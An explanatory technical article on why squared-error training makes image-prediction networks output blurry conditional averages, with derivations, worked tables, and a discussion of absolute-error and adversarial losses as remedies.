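# Why squared-error training makes blurry images, and what this teaches about choosing a loss function

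## Image prediction and the squared-error loss

Image prediction is the task of computing a picture, or part of one, from incomplete information about it. A neural network for this task outputs a grid of pixel values. During training, a loss function scores each output against the true picture, and the training procedure adjusts the network to lower that score. The usual loss function in image processing has long been the mean squared error (MSE), the average of the squared differences between output pixels and true pixels. Networks trained on it did well on the standard accuracy benchmarks, but their pictures often looked blurry. The blur has a precise mathematical cause, and the remedies all involve changing the training objective.

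### Three tasks with more than one right answer

Super-resolution means producing a high-resolution image from a low-resolution one. Ledig, Theis and colleagues (2016), in *Photo-Realistic Single Image Super-Resolution Using a Generative Adversarial Network*, enlarged photographs by a factor of four in each direction, so each input pixel corresponded to a block of sixteen output pixels. Suppose that shrinking a photograph of a zebra simply averages each block. (Real shrinking takes a weighted average over a slightly wider area, but the difference matters little here.) A block on the animal's flank with eight black and eight white pixels becomes one mid-grey pixel. There are 12,870 ways to arrange those sixteen pixels, and all of them shrink to the same grey. Most would look like static, but a stripe down either the left or the right half of the block would look like part of a zebra. The surrounding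 pixels narrow the choice but don't always settle it. *PULSE* (2020), a paper on a super-resolution method, makes the general point that many high-resolution images correspond to exactly the same low-resolution image.

Inpainting means filling in a missing region of an image. *Context Encoders* (Pathak, Krähenbühl and colleagues, 2016) opens with the example of a building facade with its centre blanked out. The regular rows of windows around the hole make it fairly obvious that another window belongs there, and a human artist had no trouble drawing one. But the surrounding windows don't determine whether the missing window's curtains are open, or exactly where the edge of its frame falls. Several fillings are equally plausible, and the original photograph contains only one of them.

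The third task is predicting the next frames of a video. In *Deep multi-scale video prediction beyond mean square error*, Mathieu, Couprie and LeCun (2015) trained a network to predict the fifth frame of sports footage from the previous four. If the fourth frame shows a tennis player with her racket raised, her arm may be a little lower in the fifth or still at the top of its swing. To predict further ahead, they fed each predicted frame back in as input, and the range of possible futures widened with each step.

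In all three tasks, one input has many possible true images, some more probable than others. Statisticians call these images and their probabilities the conditional distribution.

### Training pairs, loss and gradient descent

A network learns these tasks from training pairs, each consisting of an input and its true image. Pairs are easy to make by removing information from existing pictures, and nobody has to label them. Ledig and colleagues took 350,000 photographs from ImageNet, a large public collection, cut out squares of 96 by 96 pixels and shrank each to 24 by 24. The small square served as the input and the large one as the true image. For inpainting, one blanks out a region, and for video, one cuts a clip after the fourth frame. Each pair has only one true image, though, and the loss function scores the output against that image alone, even when many others would fit the input.

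The network is a long chain of arithmetic with adjustable numbers called weights, which are set by gradient descent. Suppose a network has a single weight *w*, its output is *w* times the input, and the only training pair is input 2, true value 6. The squared-error loss is then (2*w* − 6)². If *w* starts at 1, the output is 2 and the loss is 16. The derivative of the loss with respect to *w* is 4(2*w* − 6), which equals −16 here, so raising *w* slightly will lower the loss. Gradient descent changes *w* by a small fraction of the derivative, in the opposite direction. With a fraction of 0.05, *w* rises to 1.8 and the loss drops to 5.76. The next step takes *w* to 2.28 and the loss to about 2.07, and further steps bring *w* closer to 3, where the loss is zero.

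Real networks have far more weights, and an algorithm called backpropagation computes all the derivatives together. Each step uses a small batch of pairs. Ledig and colleagues trained their MSE network for a million steps, with sixteen squares per step. The one firm requirement for the loss function is that it have usable derivatives. The designers' goals affect the procedure only through this function, so if it has no term for sharpness, no step optimizes for sharpness.

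### The formula on four pixels

For a true image with pixel values $x_1, \dots, x_N$ and an output with values $\hat{x}_1, \dots, \hat{x}_N$, the mean squared error is

$$\mathrm{MSE} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(x_i - \hat{x}_i)^2 .$$

Training averages this again over all the pairs. For example, a four-pixel image might have a dark left column and a bright right column, with values on the usual scale from 0 (black) to 255 (white).

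| Pixel | True value | Output | Difference | Squared |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top left | 50 | 60 | −10 | 100 |
| Top right | 200 | 190 | 10 | 100 |
| Bottom left | 50 | 50 | 0 | 0 |
| Bottom right | 200 | 180 | 20 | 400 |

The squares add up to 600, and dividing by four gives an MSE of 150. The bottom right pixel accounts for two thirds of it. Because the errors are squared, one pixel that is off by 20 adds as much to the loss as four pixels that are each off by 10, so a network lowers its loss most by avoiding large errors, even if that means making many small ones.

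### Why squared error became the default

Squared error had been the dominant measure in signal processing for more than fifty years before neural networks took over image restoration. *Mean Squared Error* (Wang and Bovik, 2009) gives several reasons, most of them good. Mean squared error (MSE) takes one multiplication and two additions per pixel and has no settings to tune. It is differentiable and convex, so as a function of the output it is shaped like a bowl with a single bottom. Many classical problems can therefore be solved exactly, and gradient methods can handle many of the rest. Errors from independent sources add up. The paper also lists the less flattering reason of convention, that everyone reports MSE because everyone else's results are in MSE. Gauss, who introduced the measure in its statistical form, had already remarked that it was arbitrary in relation to the real losses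 in an application.

Software reinforced the habit of using squared error, because Caffe, a widely used package for building neural networks, offered no other loss for outputs such as pixel values. *Loss Functions for Image Restoration with Neural Networks* (Zhao, Gallo and colleagues, 2015) pointed this out and described squared error as "the default and virtually only choice" in the field.

There is a deeper justification from statistics. Suppose each true pixel equals the network's output plus a random error, independent from pixel to pixel, and suppose these errors follow a Gaussian distribution (the bell curve) with mean zero and variance $\sigma^2$. The probability density of the true image is then

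$$p(x \mid \hat{x}) = \prod_{i=1}^{N} \frac{1}{\sqrt{2\pi\sigma^2}}\, \exp\!\left(-\frac{(x_i-\hat{x}_i)^2}{2\sigma^2}\right),$$

and taking the negative logarithm gives

$$-\log p(x \mid \hat{x}) = \frac{N}{2}\log(2\pi\sigma^2) + \frac{1}{2\sigma^2}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(x_i-\hat{x}_i)^2 .$$

The first term does not depend on the output, so the true image is most probable under the output with the smallest sum of squares. Minimising MSE finds this output, which is called the maximum-likelihood output.

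Squared error assumes that pixel values follow a bell curve around the prediction. A bell curve describes electronic noise in a camera sensor fairly well. It fits the zebra badly, because a bell curve centred on mid-grey makes grey the most likely value for a pixel that is either black or white. Mathieu and colleagues made the same criticism about video, arguing that squared error assumes Gaussian data and works poorly when there are several distinct likely outcomes.

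Wang and Bovik criticize MSE for matching human perception poorly. They distorted a photograph of Einstein in six ways, including brightening it, stretching its contrast, adding noise and blurring it, and adjusted the distortions so that all six versions had nearly the same MSE, between 306 and 313. The brightened picture looks almost untouched, while others look badly damaged. Shifting the whole photograph slightly to one side raised the MSE to about 870 but barely changed how it looked. They traced such failures to assumptions in the formula, which treats every pixel as equally important and ignores the sign of each error. It also ignores how pixels are arranged, so scrambling the pixels of two images in the same way leaves the MSE between them unchanged, even though an image consists largely of the relations between its pixels.

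Wang and Bovik restored a blurred and noisy photograph twice, once with the linear filter that minimises squared error and once with a linear filter built to maximise structural similarity (SSIM), an index that compares local brightness, contrast and pattern. The first result had the lower MSE, 1,064 against 1,116, but the second looked crisper. They wanted engineers to consider the alternatives before choosing MSE, not to stop using it.

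### When the loss is also the benchmark score

Papers on image restoration seldom report MSE directly. They report the peak signal-to-noise ratio (PSNR), which compares the MSE with the square of the largest possible pixel value $L$, on a logarithmic scale in decibels (dB):

$$\mathrm{PSNR} = 10\log_{10}\frac{L^2}{\mathrm{MSE}} = 20\log_{10}L - 10\log_{10}\mathrm{MSE}.$$

For $L = 255$, the first term on the right is about 48.13, so the four-pixel image, with an MSE of 150, has a PSNR of 48.13 − 21.76, or about 26.4 dB. Halving the MSE adds about 3 dB. Because the logarithm rises with its argument, PSNR falls as MSE rises, and the output with the lowest MSE for a given image also has the highest PSNR. Wang and Bovik observe that, for images with the same range of values, PSNR contains no information that MSE does not.

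Researchers who trained on MSE and reported PSNR were training on the same score they used for evaluation. SRCNN, an early success of deep learning in super-resolution, was one such network. In *Image Super-Resolution Using Deep Convolutional Networks*, Dong, Loy and colleagues (2015) acknowledged that using MSE as the loss favours a high PSNR, and added that a network could also adapt to a better perceptual measure if that measure were differentiable. PSNR is still used in the competition described in *The Fourth Challenge on Image Super-Resolution (×4) at NTIRE 2026* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2026), which ranks one of its two tracks by PSNR and the other by a visual quality score.

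In practice, the loss and the score differ slightly. A benchmark that averages PSNR over many images weights them differently from one that averages MSE first, and evaluators often trim the borders or score brightness only. Gradient descent also may never reach the minimum, because MSE is bowl-shaped as a function of the output but not as a function of the weights, so training can get stuck. Zhao and colleagues trained the same super-resolution network once on squared error and once on absolute error (the average size of the differences, without squaring). The absolute-error version had the higher PSNR, 31.26 dB against 30.66. On a second task, removing noise while reconstructing colour, they took the network trained on squared error and continued its training on absolute error. Its squared error fell, which suggests that it had been stuck. In video prediction, the squared-error network of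 Mathieu and colleagues scored 27.6 dB on the moving parts of the next frame, while repeating the last input frame scored 28.6.

### High scores, blurry pictures

Ledig and colleagues trained a network called SRResNet on MSE and obtained the highest PSNR reported until then for fourfold enlargement on three standard test sets. They then had 26 people rate its enlarged images, the output of older methods and the original photographs from 1 (bad) to 5 (excellent). These are the average ratings for BSD100, a set of 100 photographs.

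| Method | PSNR (dB) | Mean human rating |
|---|---|---|
| Nearest neighbour (copying pixels) | 25.02 | 1.11 |
| Bicubic (smooth interpolation) | 25.94 | 1.47 |
| SRCNN | 26.68 | 1.87 |
| SelfExSR | 26.83 | 1.89 |
| ESPCN | 27.02 | 2.01 |
| DRCN | 27.21 | 2.12 |
| SRResNet, trained on MSE | 27.58 | 2.29 |
| SRGAN | 25.16 | 3.56 |
| Original photographs | infinite | 4.46 |

PSNR and human rating rise together in the table down to SRResNet, so a researcher who looked only at those seven methods would have had good reason to trust PSNR. SRGAN breaks this pattern. It has the same architecture as SRResNet and started from SRResNet's trained weights, so the main change was the loss function, which now included a second network's estimate of whether an image looked real. SRGAN's PSNR fell below that of plain interpolation, but its human rating was more than a point higher than SRResNet's.

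The raters were reacting to texture. Ledig and colleagues describe the MSE results as overly smooth and lacking fine detail. The other two tasks had the same fault. Pathak and colleagues found that squared error gave a rough outline of the missing content but often no fine detail, and the video predictions blurred more with every frame into the future. Wang and Bovik's objections explain how a score and a viewer can disagree about an image, but not why the result is blur each time, when wrong brightness or added noise can produce just as much squared error. The results are blurry because, in these open-ended tasks, many sharp images fit one input, and the output with the lowest expected squared error is their average.

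## Why the lowest squared error belongs to an average

Take a single pixel on a scale from 0 (black) to 1 (white), and suppose the input leaves two possibilities for it, black or white, each with probability one half. The network has to output one number $c$. If the pixel is black the squared error is $c^2$, and if it is white the squared error is $(1-c)^2$. The expected squared error, which weights each case by its probability, is

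$$\tfrac12 c^2 + \tfrac12 (1-c)^2 = \left(c-\tfrac12\right)^2 + \tfrac14 .$$

This is lowest at $c = 0.5$, where it equals 0.25. Black and white each have an expected squared error of 0.5, even though the true value is always one of them and never grey. On a picture made of such pixels, plain grey would score about 3 dB higher in PSNR than a black-and-white guess. Mathieu and colleagues argued that for any two equally likely pixel values, the midpoint minimises the squared error even if it hardly ever occurs.

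Gradient descent converges to grey even though no training pair contains it. The derivative of the squared error with respect to the output $c$ is $2(c-x)$, where $x$ is the true value. At $c = 0.5$, the derivative is −1 for a white pixel and +1 for a black one, and over many pairs these cancel. At $c = 0.8$, the derivatives are −0.4 and +1.6, so the average step moves the output back towards grey.

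### The proof for whole images

Write $y$ for the input, $x$ for the true image and $\hat{x}$ for the network's output. The conditional mean $m(y) = \mathbb{E}[x \mid y]$ is the average of all the true images that could go with $y$, weighted by their probabilities. Start with one pixel and one fixed input, and add and subtract $m$ inside the square:

$$\mathbb{E}\big[(x-\hat{x})^2 \mid y\big] = \mathbb{E}\big[(x-m)^2 \mid y\big] + 2(m-\hat{x})\,\mathbb{E}\big[x-m \mid y\big] + (m-\hat{x})^2 .$$

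The factor $(m-\hat{x})$ comes out of the expectation because neither number varies once the input is fixed. The expectation it multiplies is zero, since $m$ is by definition the average of $x$. The middle term therefore vanishes. The squared error of an image is the sum over its pixels, so the same split holds for whole images, and averaging over all inputs gives

$$\mathbb{E}\,\lVert x-\hat{x}(y)\rVert^2 = \mathbb{E}\,\lVert m(y)-\hat{x}(y)\rVert^2 + \mathbb{E}\big[\mathrm{Var}(x \mid y)\big].$$

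The first term on the right is the squared distance from the output to the conditional mean, and it is zero only when they are equal. The second is the conditional variance, the spread of the possible true images around their mean. It doesn't contain $\hat{x}$, so no choice of network can lower it.

*The conditional-mean barrier* (Chen, 2026), a tutorial for computational scientists, stresses how little this old theorem assumes. Unlike the maximum-likelihood argument, it does not need the true values to follow a bell curve, and it allows any relation between input and output. Training on squared error therefore pulls the network towards the mean even for a zebra's stripes.

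Chen illustrates the floor with a toy problem in which the true value lies, with equal probability, on one of two wavy curves. The total variance of the values is 0.795, of which 0.295 is conditional variance. Chen fitted polynomials of degree 0 to 30 by least squares. The degree-9 polynomial had a test error of 0.302, and higher degrees brought no real improvement. The better fits all ran between the two curves, where there were no data points. A more informative input could lower the floor, because it would change the conditional distribution. For example, an extra frame of video might show which way the tennis player's arm is moving.

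A network trained with squared error learns an average even though, in image tasks, it is rarely given the same input twice. In *Trained Model in Supervised Deep Learning is a Conditional Risk Minimizer*, Xie, Wu and colleagues (2022) proved that the expected squared error against the single true images differs from that against the conditional means only by a constant. The constant has no effect on the derivatives, so throughout training, using ordinary pairs amounts to using the averages, which nobody could collect.

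### From average to blur

The average that minimizes squared error is not always blurry. If two candidate images differ only in overall brightness, their average is about as sharp as either. Blur comes from uncertainty about position. *Noise2Noise* (2018), a paper on training image restorers without clean examples, explains that super-resolution results are smooth because shrinking an image destroys the exact positions of its edges, so the network averages over edges shifted by different amounts.

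Suppose a row of eight pixels is black on the left and white on the right, and the boundary is equally likely to fall in any of five places. The table lists the expected squared error of each candidate output, summed over the row.

| Output | Pixel values | Expected squared error |
|---|---|---|
| Edge in first place | 0, 0, 1, 1, 1, 1, 1, 1 | 2.0 |
| Edge in second place | 0, 0, 0, 1, 1, 1, 1, 1 | 1.4 |
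| Edge in third place | 0, 0, 0, 0, 1, 1, 1, 1 | 1.2 |
| Edge in fourth place | 0, 0, 0, 0, 0, 1, 1, 1 | 1.4 |
| Edge in fifth place | 0, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0, 1, 1 | 2.0 |
| Average of all five | 0, 0, 0.2, 0.4, 0.6, 0.8, 1, 1 | 0.8 |

The average is a ramp over the four uncertain pixels, so it looks like an out-of-focus edge. Its expected squared error is a third lower than that of the best sharp edge.

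For texture, consider stripes whose brightness varies as $\cos(2\pi f u)$, where $u$ is the position in pixels and $f$ the frequency, one divided by the period. If the stripes may be shifted by a random distance $d$, and shifts to the left and right are equally likely, the sine terms cancel and the average is

$$\mathbb{E}\big[\cos(2\pi f(u-d))\big] = \cos(2\pi f u)\;\mathbb{E}\big[\cos(2\pi f d)\big].$$

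The stripes stay where they were and lose contrast. If $d$ follows a bell curve with standard deviation $s$, the fraction of contrast that survives is $\exp(-2\pi^2 f^2 s^2)$. For an uncertainty of just one pixel ($s = 1$) this gives:

| Period of the stripes (pixels) | Contrast that survives |
|---|---|
| 2 | 0.7% |
| 4 | 29% |
| 8 | 73% |
| 16 | 93% |
| 32 | 98% |

Fine texture almost disappears, while broad shapes remain nearly intact. The same averaging occurs when a telescope shakes during a long exposure. *Diagnosing space telescope misalignment and jitter using stellar images* (2008) calculates the resulting blur of a star by averaging the shifts over time. A Gaussian blur filter also weakens stripes by this formula, and a wider blur lets through a narrower band of frequencies (*Gaussian Blur and Relative Edge Response*, 2023). In this simple model, then, averaging over shifts is the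 same operation as blurring a sharp picture.

In a real picture, each edge has its own uncertainty, rather than the whole picture shifting together. In fourfold super-resolution, the input has one sample for every four output pixels in each direction. This is too few to represent stripes with a period shorter than eight output pixels, so the position of those stripes can be completely unknown. If a zebra's black stripe is equally likely to fill the left or right half of a four-by-four block, the average is the same mid-grey everywhere, and the output with the lowest expected squared error is the input pixel copied sixteen times. The animal's outline is blurred less relative to its size, because the input determines its position to within a small fraction of that size.

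Some averages look more like a double exposure than a blur. If the curtains on a hidden window could be open or closed, the average of the two images shows a translucent curtain.

### Absolute error and the median

Xie and colleagues proved that, with other loss functions too, a sufficiently flexible network learns, for each input, the output with the lowest expected loss over the conditional distribution. For absolute error, this output is the median, the value with no more than half of the probability on either side.

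Suppose a pixel is white (1) with probability 0.6 and black (0) with probability 0.4. The output that minimizes expected squared error is 0.6, a light grey. The expected absolute error of an output $c$ is $0.6(1-c) + 0.4c = 0.6 - 0.2c$, which is lowest at $c = 1$, pure white. In the row of eight pixels, minimizing absolute error means taking the median of each pixel, which gives exactly the edge in third place, with no blur.

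Absolute error fails because minimizing it gives the median of each pixel separately, and those medians may not form a possible image. Suppose a white whisker, one pixel wide, is equally likely to lie in any of three neighbouring columns on a black background. Each column is black with probability two thirds, so every median is black and the whisker vanishes, although every candidate image has one. Minimizing squared error gives the average instead, which leaves a faint smear across the three columns.

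Mathieu and colleagues trained video predictors with squared error and with absolute error. Absolute error raised the PSNR of the next frame from 27.6 to 28.7 dB, but their sharpness score only rose from 24.7 to 24.8. That score compares the brightness steps between neighbouring pixels in the output and the true frame. It is an imperfect measure of blur, since it also falls when a crisp edge is in the wrong place. Repeating the last input frame scored only 24.6, even though that frame is real footage. Mathieu and colleagues argued on theoretical grounds that absolute error reduces the blur without removing it, because it picks a median.

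### Do trained networks output the average?

The theorem describes the best possible output, and a real network's output could differ from it. This is hard to check because nobody has the conditional mean of a photograph. Xie and colleagues approximated it with a diffusion model, which turns random noise into an image in many small steps and produces a different image on each run. The task was to enlarge ImageNet photographs from 64 by 64 to 256 by 256 pixels, and for each input they averaged 100 high-resolution samples from the model. They also trained a plain network on squared error.

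| Comparison | PSNR (dB) |
|---|---|
| Plain network and average of samples | 37.5 |
| Plain network and true image | 27.3 |
| Average of samples and true image | 27.6 |

The plain network's output was about 10 dB closer to the average of the diffusion model's samples than to the photographs it had trained on. This evidence is good but not quite independent, because the samples only approximate the conditional distribution, and Xie and colleagues adapted the plain network's architecture from the diffusion model's, so the two models may share some errors.

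They then trained another network to predict, from the input, the squared difference between the true image and the first network's output. By the same theorem, this network should learn the conditional variance at each pixel. Its predictions came close to the variance among the 100 samples. A user could consult this map of variances to see which parts of an enlarged picture to trust least.

*An analytic theory of convolutional neural network inverse problems solvers* (Nguyen, Do and colleagues, 2026) shows that if the only possible images are those in a finite training set, the output that minimises the squared error is a weighted average of them. As the noise in the input shrinks, nearly all the weight goes to the single best match. A network that could compute any function could therefore memorise its training set and return sharp images from it, usually the wrong ones for a new input.

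Convolutional networks, the usual kind for images, have less freedom because they compute every output pixel by the same rule, from a limited patch of the input around it. Nguyen and colleagues derived the best rule under this restriction. Each output pixel is a weighted average of the centre pixels of all training patches, with more weight on patches that match the input patch better. They then trained three architectures on 10,000 images of 32 by 32 pixels to remove noise, fill in a hidden square and undo blur. The outputs agreed with the formula at a PSNR of roughly 25 dB or more, a typical difference of under 6 percent of the brightness range. Agreement was worst for new images with little noise, which tend to lie far from anything in the training set. On real MRI scans of knees it was above 28 dB, even for scans outside the training set. Most of these images are tiny, because the formula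 is slow to compute, and the networks had a limited field of view. Within those limits, a trained network does compute an average over training patches that resemble the input patch.

### Blur with other causes

Some blurry pictures have little to do with an open-ended task, and changing the loss function may not be the best remedy for them.

The network may fit badly. Copying the last frame of a video is one function of the input, so the conditional mean can't have a higher expected squared error than copying. Yet the squared-error network of Mathieu and colleagues scored a decibel below copying on the moving parts of the next frame. It was evidently well short of the conditional mean on those clips, perhaps partly because they came from a different collection than the training videos. A better architecture helps reduce this kind of error. Processing the frames at several scales had already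 raised the network's PSNR from 26.5 to 27.6 dB, though the sharpness score stayed at 24.7.

A narrow field of view also adds blur, because a network given only a small patch averages over everything consistent with that patch, including possibilities that the rest of the image rules out. Nguyen and colleagues also point to spectral bias, the tendency of neural networks to learn smooth functions more readily than rapidly varying ones. When they smoothed their formula to imitate this bias, it matched the trained network better by 1 to 3 dB.

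Autoencoders are a special case because their input is also the target output, so each input has only one right answer. The network compresses the image into a short code and then reconstructs it. *Explicitly Minimizing the Blur Error of Variational Autoencoders* (Bredell, Flouris and colleagues, 2023) used codes of 256 numbers, too few to reconstruct a photograph perfectly. The network has to lose some information, and losing fine detail adds the least to the squared error. The power of natural images falls roughly with the square of the frequency, so detail ten times finer has about a hundredth of the power. The averaging theorem still applies if one treats the code as the input, since many photographs can share nearly the same code. But here the compression creates the ambiguity, and a longer code would reduce it.

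Averaging can blur an image even after the network has produced its output. Mathieu and colleagues describe an earlier video predictor that built its frames from patches and averaged 64 overlapping versions to hide the seams.

### Telling a weak model from the floor

A high error after training may mean that the model is too weak or that it has reached the lowest possible error, and you can't tell which from the size of the error. Chen's test uses the residual, the true value minus the prediction. If the model predicts the conditional mean, the residual averages to zero for every input, so it is uncorrelated with every function of the input. If some function of the input correlates with the residual, a better model could remove that part of the error. The squared correlation is the share of the residual variance that a linear correction using that function would remove.

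The test needs fresh data because least-squares fitting forces the training residuals to be uncorrelated with the model's terms. Chen also sets a fixed threshold, 1 percent in the examples, instead of relying on statistical significance, because with enough data even a negligible correlation becomes significant. In the problem with two wavy curves, one function could still remove 43 percent of the residual variance after a quadratic fit. After the degree-9 fit, the largest such share was 0.1 percent, and the residual variance was 0.296 against a true floor of 0.295.

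The second example is Lorenz-96, a toy model of the atmosphere. Chen simulated a version with eight slow variables arranged in a ring, each coupled to eight fast ones. The models, again polynomials rather than neural networks, predicted the combined push of the fast variables on a slow one from that slow variable and its two neighbours. After a linear fit, the best correction could remove 19.3 percent of the residual variance, compared with 4.7 percent after a quadratic fit and 0.34 percent after a cubic, which passed the test. The cubic's mean squared residual was 1.82, against a total variance of 7.10, so Chen concludes that about 26 percent of the push can't be predicted from those three variables. This estimate is rough, because the cubic left 32 percent unexplained on a separate stretch of the simulation.

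The conclusion that a model has reached the floor rests on finding no structure, but the search may have missed some. Chen acknowledges this and advises widening the search until nothing changes. That is easy with three inputs, which have only 83 products up to degree six. A grey image of 24 by 24 pixels has over 32 million products up to degree three alone, so the test would leave much more doubt on a super-resolution network.

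### Why random noise does not help

If many images fit one input $y$, one might want a network that outputs a different one each time. Chen proves that feeding the network random numbers $z$ along with $y$, so that its output $g(y,z)$ can vary, does not achieve this as long as training compares each output with its paired true image by squared error.

The proof uses the earlier result twice. For one pixel and any fixed $z$, the expected squared error is $\mathrm{Var}(x \mid y) + (m-g)^2$, just as before. Now let $\bar{g}(y)$ be the average of $g(y,z)$ over the random numbers. Splitting $m-g$ into $(m-\bar{g}) + (\bar{g}-g)$ and averaging over $z$ makes the cross term vanish again, because $\bar{g}-g$ averages to zero. Averaging over the inputs as well gives

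$$\mathbb{E}\big[(x-g)^2\big] = \mathbb{E}\big[\mathrm{Var}(x \mid y)\big] + \mathbb{E}\big[(m-\bar{g})^2\big] + \mathbb{E}\big[\mathrm{Var}_z(g)\big].$$

The last term is the variance of the network's output, and it adds to the loss even when the variation is realistic. The loss is therefore lowest when the output doesn't vary and equals the conditional mean. For the black-or-white pixel, a network that outputs black half the time and white half the time has exactly the right distribution, but its expected squared error is 0.25 + 0 + 0.25 = 0.5, twice that of constant grey. When Chen trained a model with a random component on the two wavy curves, the average variance of its output fell from 0.64 to 0.0000001.

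People who build image generators noticed this before they could explain it. Mathieu and colleagues tested their adversarial video predictor, which kept a squared-error term, with and without random noise. They saw no difference and left the noise out. Lee, Ha and Kim (2019), in *Harmonizing Maximum Likelihood with GANs for Multimodal Conditional Generation*, traced such failures to the same split of the squared error. They trained a network to turn street layouts into photographs, using absolute error plus a loss that rewards realism. Four different noise inputs produced almost identical pictures.

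The effect is weaker, but still present, when the loss compares the true image with the average of several outputs instead of with each one. The average of eight independent outputs has an eighth of the variance of one, so the last term shrinks to an eighth but is still lowest when the variance is zero. *A Regularized Conditional GAN for Posterior Sampling in Image Recovery Problems* (2022) proves this for any finite number of outputs and reports the resulting loss of variety in MRI reconstruction.

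A different loss can preserve the randomness. Chen kept the cubic prediction for Lorenz-96 and trained only the size $\sigma$ of a random term added to it, using the negative log-likelihood of a bell curve. For a residual $r$, this loss is $\log\sigma + r^2/(2\sigma^2)$, up to a constant. The first term penalizes a large $\sigma$ and the second a small one, and the expected loss is lowest when $\sigma^2$ equals the expected squared residual. Chen then simulated the slow variables alone, replacing the fast ones with the predicted push. With only the mean prediction, each slow variable varied as much as it should, but the total energy of the system had only 4.6 percent of its proper variance. Adding the random term raised this to 53 percent.

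The same repair would do little for a picture of a zebra. Adding independent noise to each pixel, even with the right variance, would turn the grey block into grain, not stripes, because neighbouring pixels in a stripe are black or white together.

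## Adversarial training: a second network that judges realism

Squared error gives the blurry average the best score, so fixing the blur requires a loss that scores a sharp, plausible picture better. Nobody knows how to write "looks like a real photograph" as a formula. In *Generative Adversarial Nets*, Goodfellow, Pouget-Abadie and colleagues (2014) trained a second network to learn from examples how real pictures differ from generated ones. This network, the discriminator, takes a picture and estimates the probability that it is real. The network that makes the pictures is called the generator. The paper compares the generator to counterfeiters and the discriminator to police, with each side improving because the other does.

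Their generator made images from random noise, with no input to match. Mathieu and colleagues adapted the method to video, where the generator starts from the four previous frames.

### One training round

A round has two halves. In the first, the generator predicts the next frame of a clip, and the discriminator receives two sequences, one ending in the true frame $x$ and the other in the predicted frame $\hat{x}$. The earlier frames are real in both, so the discriminator can also learn to check whether the motion continues sensibly. Its loss is

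$$-\log D(x) - \log\big(1 - D(\hat{x})\big),$$

where $D$ is its output for each sequence. If it gives the true frame 0.6 and the predicted one 0.5, the loss is 1.20. At 0.9 and 0.2 the loss would be 0.33. One step of gradient descent moves the discriminator's weights in that direction while the generator's weights stay fixed.

The second half of each round uses a different clip and freezes the discriminator instead. The generator's loss is $-\log D(\hat{x})$, which is 1.61 when the discriminator gives the predicted frame 0.2 and 0.69 when it gives 0.5. Because the discriminator is a differentiable function of the pixels, backpropagation can run through it to find how each pixel should change to make the frame look more real, and then how each of the generator's weights should change. If soft edges distinguish the fakes from the real frames, the derivatives push the generator towards harder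 edges.

Goodfellow and colleagues first had the generator minimize $\log(1-D(\hat{x}))$, which also falls as $D$ rises, but this works badly early in training. Let $a$ be the discriminator's raw score, which gives the probability $D = 1/(1+e^{-a})$. The derivative of $\log(1-D)$ with respect to $a$ is $-D$, and that of $-\log D$ is $-(1-D)$. When the generator is still poor and $D$ is 0.01, the first has size 0.01 and the second 0.99, so minimizing $-\log D$ gives the generator a much stronger training signal.

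### Why the average fails and either future passes

Suppose a clip has two equally likely next frames, one with a tennis player's racket raised and one with it lower. A network trained on squared error outputs their average, which shows two faint rackets. As Mathieu and colleagues argued, real clips don't continue like that, so the discriminator can easily learn to reject the average. It can't reject either sharp frame as easily, because both could have come from the dataset.

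To put numbers on this, consider the best possible discriminator. If an image has probability $p$ among the real images and $q$ among the generated ones, its contribution to the discriminator's expected score is $p\log D + q\log(1-D)$. The derivative is zero where $p/D = q/(1-D)$, which gives

$$D^* = \frac{p}{p+q}.$$

This is the proportion of real copies among all copies of that image. The table shows it for the pixel that is black or white with probability one half. The last column is the average of $\log D$ on real pixels plus the average of $\log(1-D)$ on generated ones, the sum that the discriminator raises and the generator lowers.

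| Generator's output | Expected squared error | $D^*$ for that output | Adversarial objective |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always grey | 0.25 | 0 | 0 |
| Always black | 0.5 | 1/3 | −0.95 |
| Black or white at random, half each | 0.5 | 1/2 | −1.39 |

Grey has the best squared error but the worst adversarial score. Goodfellow and colleagues proved that the lowest value of the objective is $-\log 4$, about −1.39, and that the generator reaches it only when its images have the same distribution as the real ones. For image prediction, the ideal output is therefore a sample from the conditional distribution.

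A generator that always outputs black gets a middling score because a perfect discriminator could detect that black is twice as common among the fakes as among the real pixels. In practice, a training set rarely contains the same clip twice with different endings, so a discriminator has little chance to learn how often each future follows. A generator that always picks one plausible future can therefore go undetected.

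### What each term does

The adversarial loss in this form seldom works alone. Mathieu and colleagues found that minimizing only this loss can make training unstable. The generator finds frames that fool the discriminator without resembling the true one, the discriminator learns to reject them, and the generator moves on to other frames of the same kind. They therefore trained the generator on a combined loss,

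$$\mathcal{L} = \lambda_{\mathrm{pix}}\,\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{pix}} + \lambda_{\mathrm{adv}}\,\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{adv}},$$

where the first term is squared or absolute error and the second is $-\log D(\hat{x})$. The pixel term alone gives a blurry picture with roughly the right layout. The adversarial term alone can give a sharp picture of something else. Together they favour a sharp picture that stays fairly close to the average.

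The adversarial loss sharpens the image only if its weight is large enough. Changing the uncertain pixel from grey to black raises its expected squared error by 0.25. If the discriminator currently gives grey a score of 0.1 and black a score of 0.5, the same change lowers the adversarial loss from 2.30 to 0.69. With a pixel weight of 1, black therefore has the lower total loss only if the adversarial weight exceeds about 0.16. Below that, the generator stays near grey. Mathieu and colleagues used a pixel weight of 1 and an adversarial weight of 0.05, and described this as a tradeoff between sharpness and similarity to the true frame. Such a tradeoff is provably unavoidable, even for the best possible networks.

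### The video experiment

Mathieu and colleagues trained on 32 by 32 pixel patches from sports videos, choosing those with enough movement. They tested on 378 clips from UCF101, a collection of videos of human actions, and scored only the moving areas, because a network can predict a still background by copying an earlier frame. Some of the networks also used a gradient difference loss, which compares the difference in brightness between neighbouring pixels in the prediction with the same difference in the true frame. To predict the second frame in the table, the networks used their first predicted frame as input.

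| Method | Extra fine-tuning on larger patches | First frame, PSNR (dB) | Second frame, PSNR (dB) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Squared error | No | 27.6 | 22.5 |
| Absolute error | No | 28.7 | 23.8 |
| Absolute error and gradient difference | No | 29.4 | 24.9 |
| Absolute error and gradient difference | Yes | 29.9 | 26.4 |
| Squared error and adversarial | Yes | 30.6 | 26.1 |
| Pixel error, adversarial and gradient difference | Yes | 31.5 | 28.0 |
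| Repeating the last input frame | – | 28.6 | 26.3 |
| Continuing the estimated motion | – | 31.6 | 28.2 |

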